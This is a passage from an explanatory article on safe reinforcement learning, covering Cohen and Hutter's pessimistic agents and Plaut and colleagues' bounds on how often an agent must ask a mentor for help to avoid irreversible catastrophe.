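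The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in 100,000, a 5% limit requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent's belief in the true world, along with its belief in $\mu_E$, can rise before it takes over.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. But they give no limit on the number of questions, and the calculations are intractable for any rich set of possible worlds. The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be beneficial, because nothing in its data distinguishes them from disasters. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to pick between two actions, the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

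### How many questions are enough?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives an explicit limit on the number of questions the agent asks its mentor. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent observes a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor. Action $a$ avoids catastrophe in round $t$ with probability $m_t(x,a)$, which the agent never observes. The agent's chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is the product of these probabilities across the rounds, and its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus its own.

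The main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for any two situations

$$\big|m_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - m_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If situation $x$ is similar to $x'$, following the mentor's advice for $x'$ in $x$ is almost as safe as following the advice for $x$. The agent doesn't need to know $L$.

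This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the other sections. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. With $L = 1$, each mistake has an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000.

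The agent therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, such as rules with a single cut-off. For some classes, including this one, the situations must also not be too concentrated in any one region. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy's action differs from the mentor's. The agent asks the mentor some questions at random to keep the weights accurate and limit the number of mistakes. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action that the agent is about to take.

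Both the regret and the share of rounds with questions then approach zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Increase in $T$ that halves the regret limit | Increase in $T$ that halves the limit on the share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 32 times | About 1,000 times |
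| 5 | About 2,000 times | About 4 million times |
| 10 | About 2 million times | About 4 trillion times |

These are upper limits, so the algorithm may need fewer questions in practice. But asking a mentor doesn't remove the problem with high dimensions, because the agent still has to get advice covering the space of situations.

Access to a mentor doesn't remove the need for smoothness. If any departure from the mentor's choice were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general unless it asks constantly. Photographs of an edible mushroom and a deadly one, for example, may be almost identical. Applying advice about the first to the second would then be fatal, unless the agent describes mushrooms by features that separate them.

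In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to Markov decision processes in which actions can have permanent effects. They prove that, under standard learning assumptions, an agent can earn nearly as much reward per step as its benchmark while asking for help less and less often. The agent doesn't need resets or a finite set of states.

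### When the mentor doesn't know the danger

Cohen and Hutter argue that a mentor doesn't have to recognise a danger, only to avoid causing it. This is their reply to the objection that relying on a mentor just moves the problem of knowing what is dangerous from the learner to the mentor. They contrast the mentor with a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong. The supervisor may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but a mentor is unlikely to carry out such a sequence by accident. For instance, a technician who always follows the same start-up procedure may not know that another order would destroy the machine, but an agent that respects precedent would still avoid that order.

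This works well for dangers that arise only from unusual behaviour. It doesn't help when ordinary behaviour is dangerous, such as walking across a slowly rotting floor. And once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid causing it again.

Plaut and colleagues accept more of the objection. Their guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 90% chance of survival, the agent has about the same chance. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. That could rule out sending a rover across terrain that nobody has crossed.
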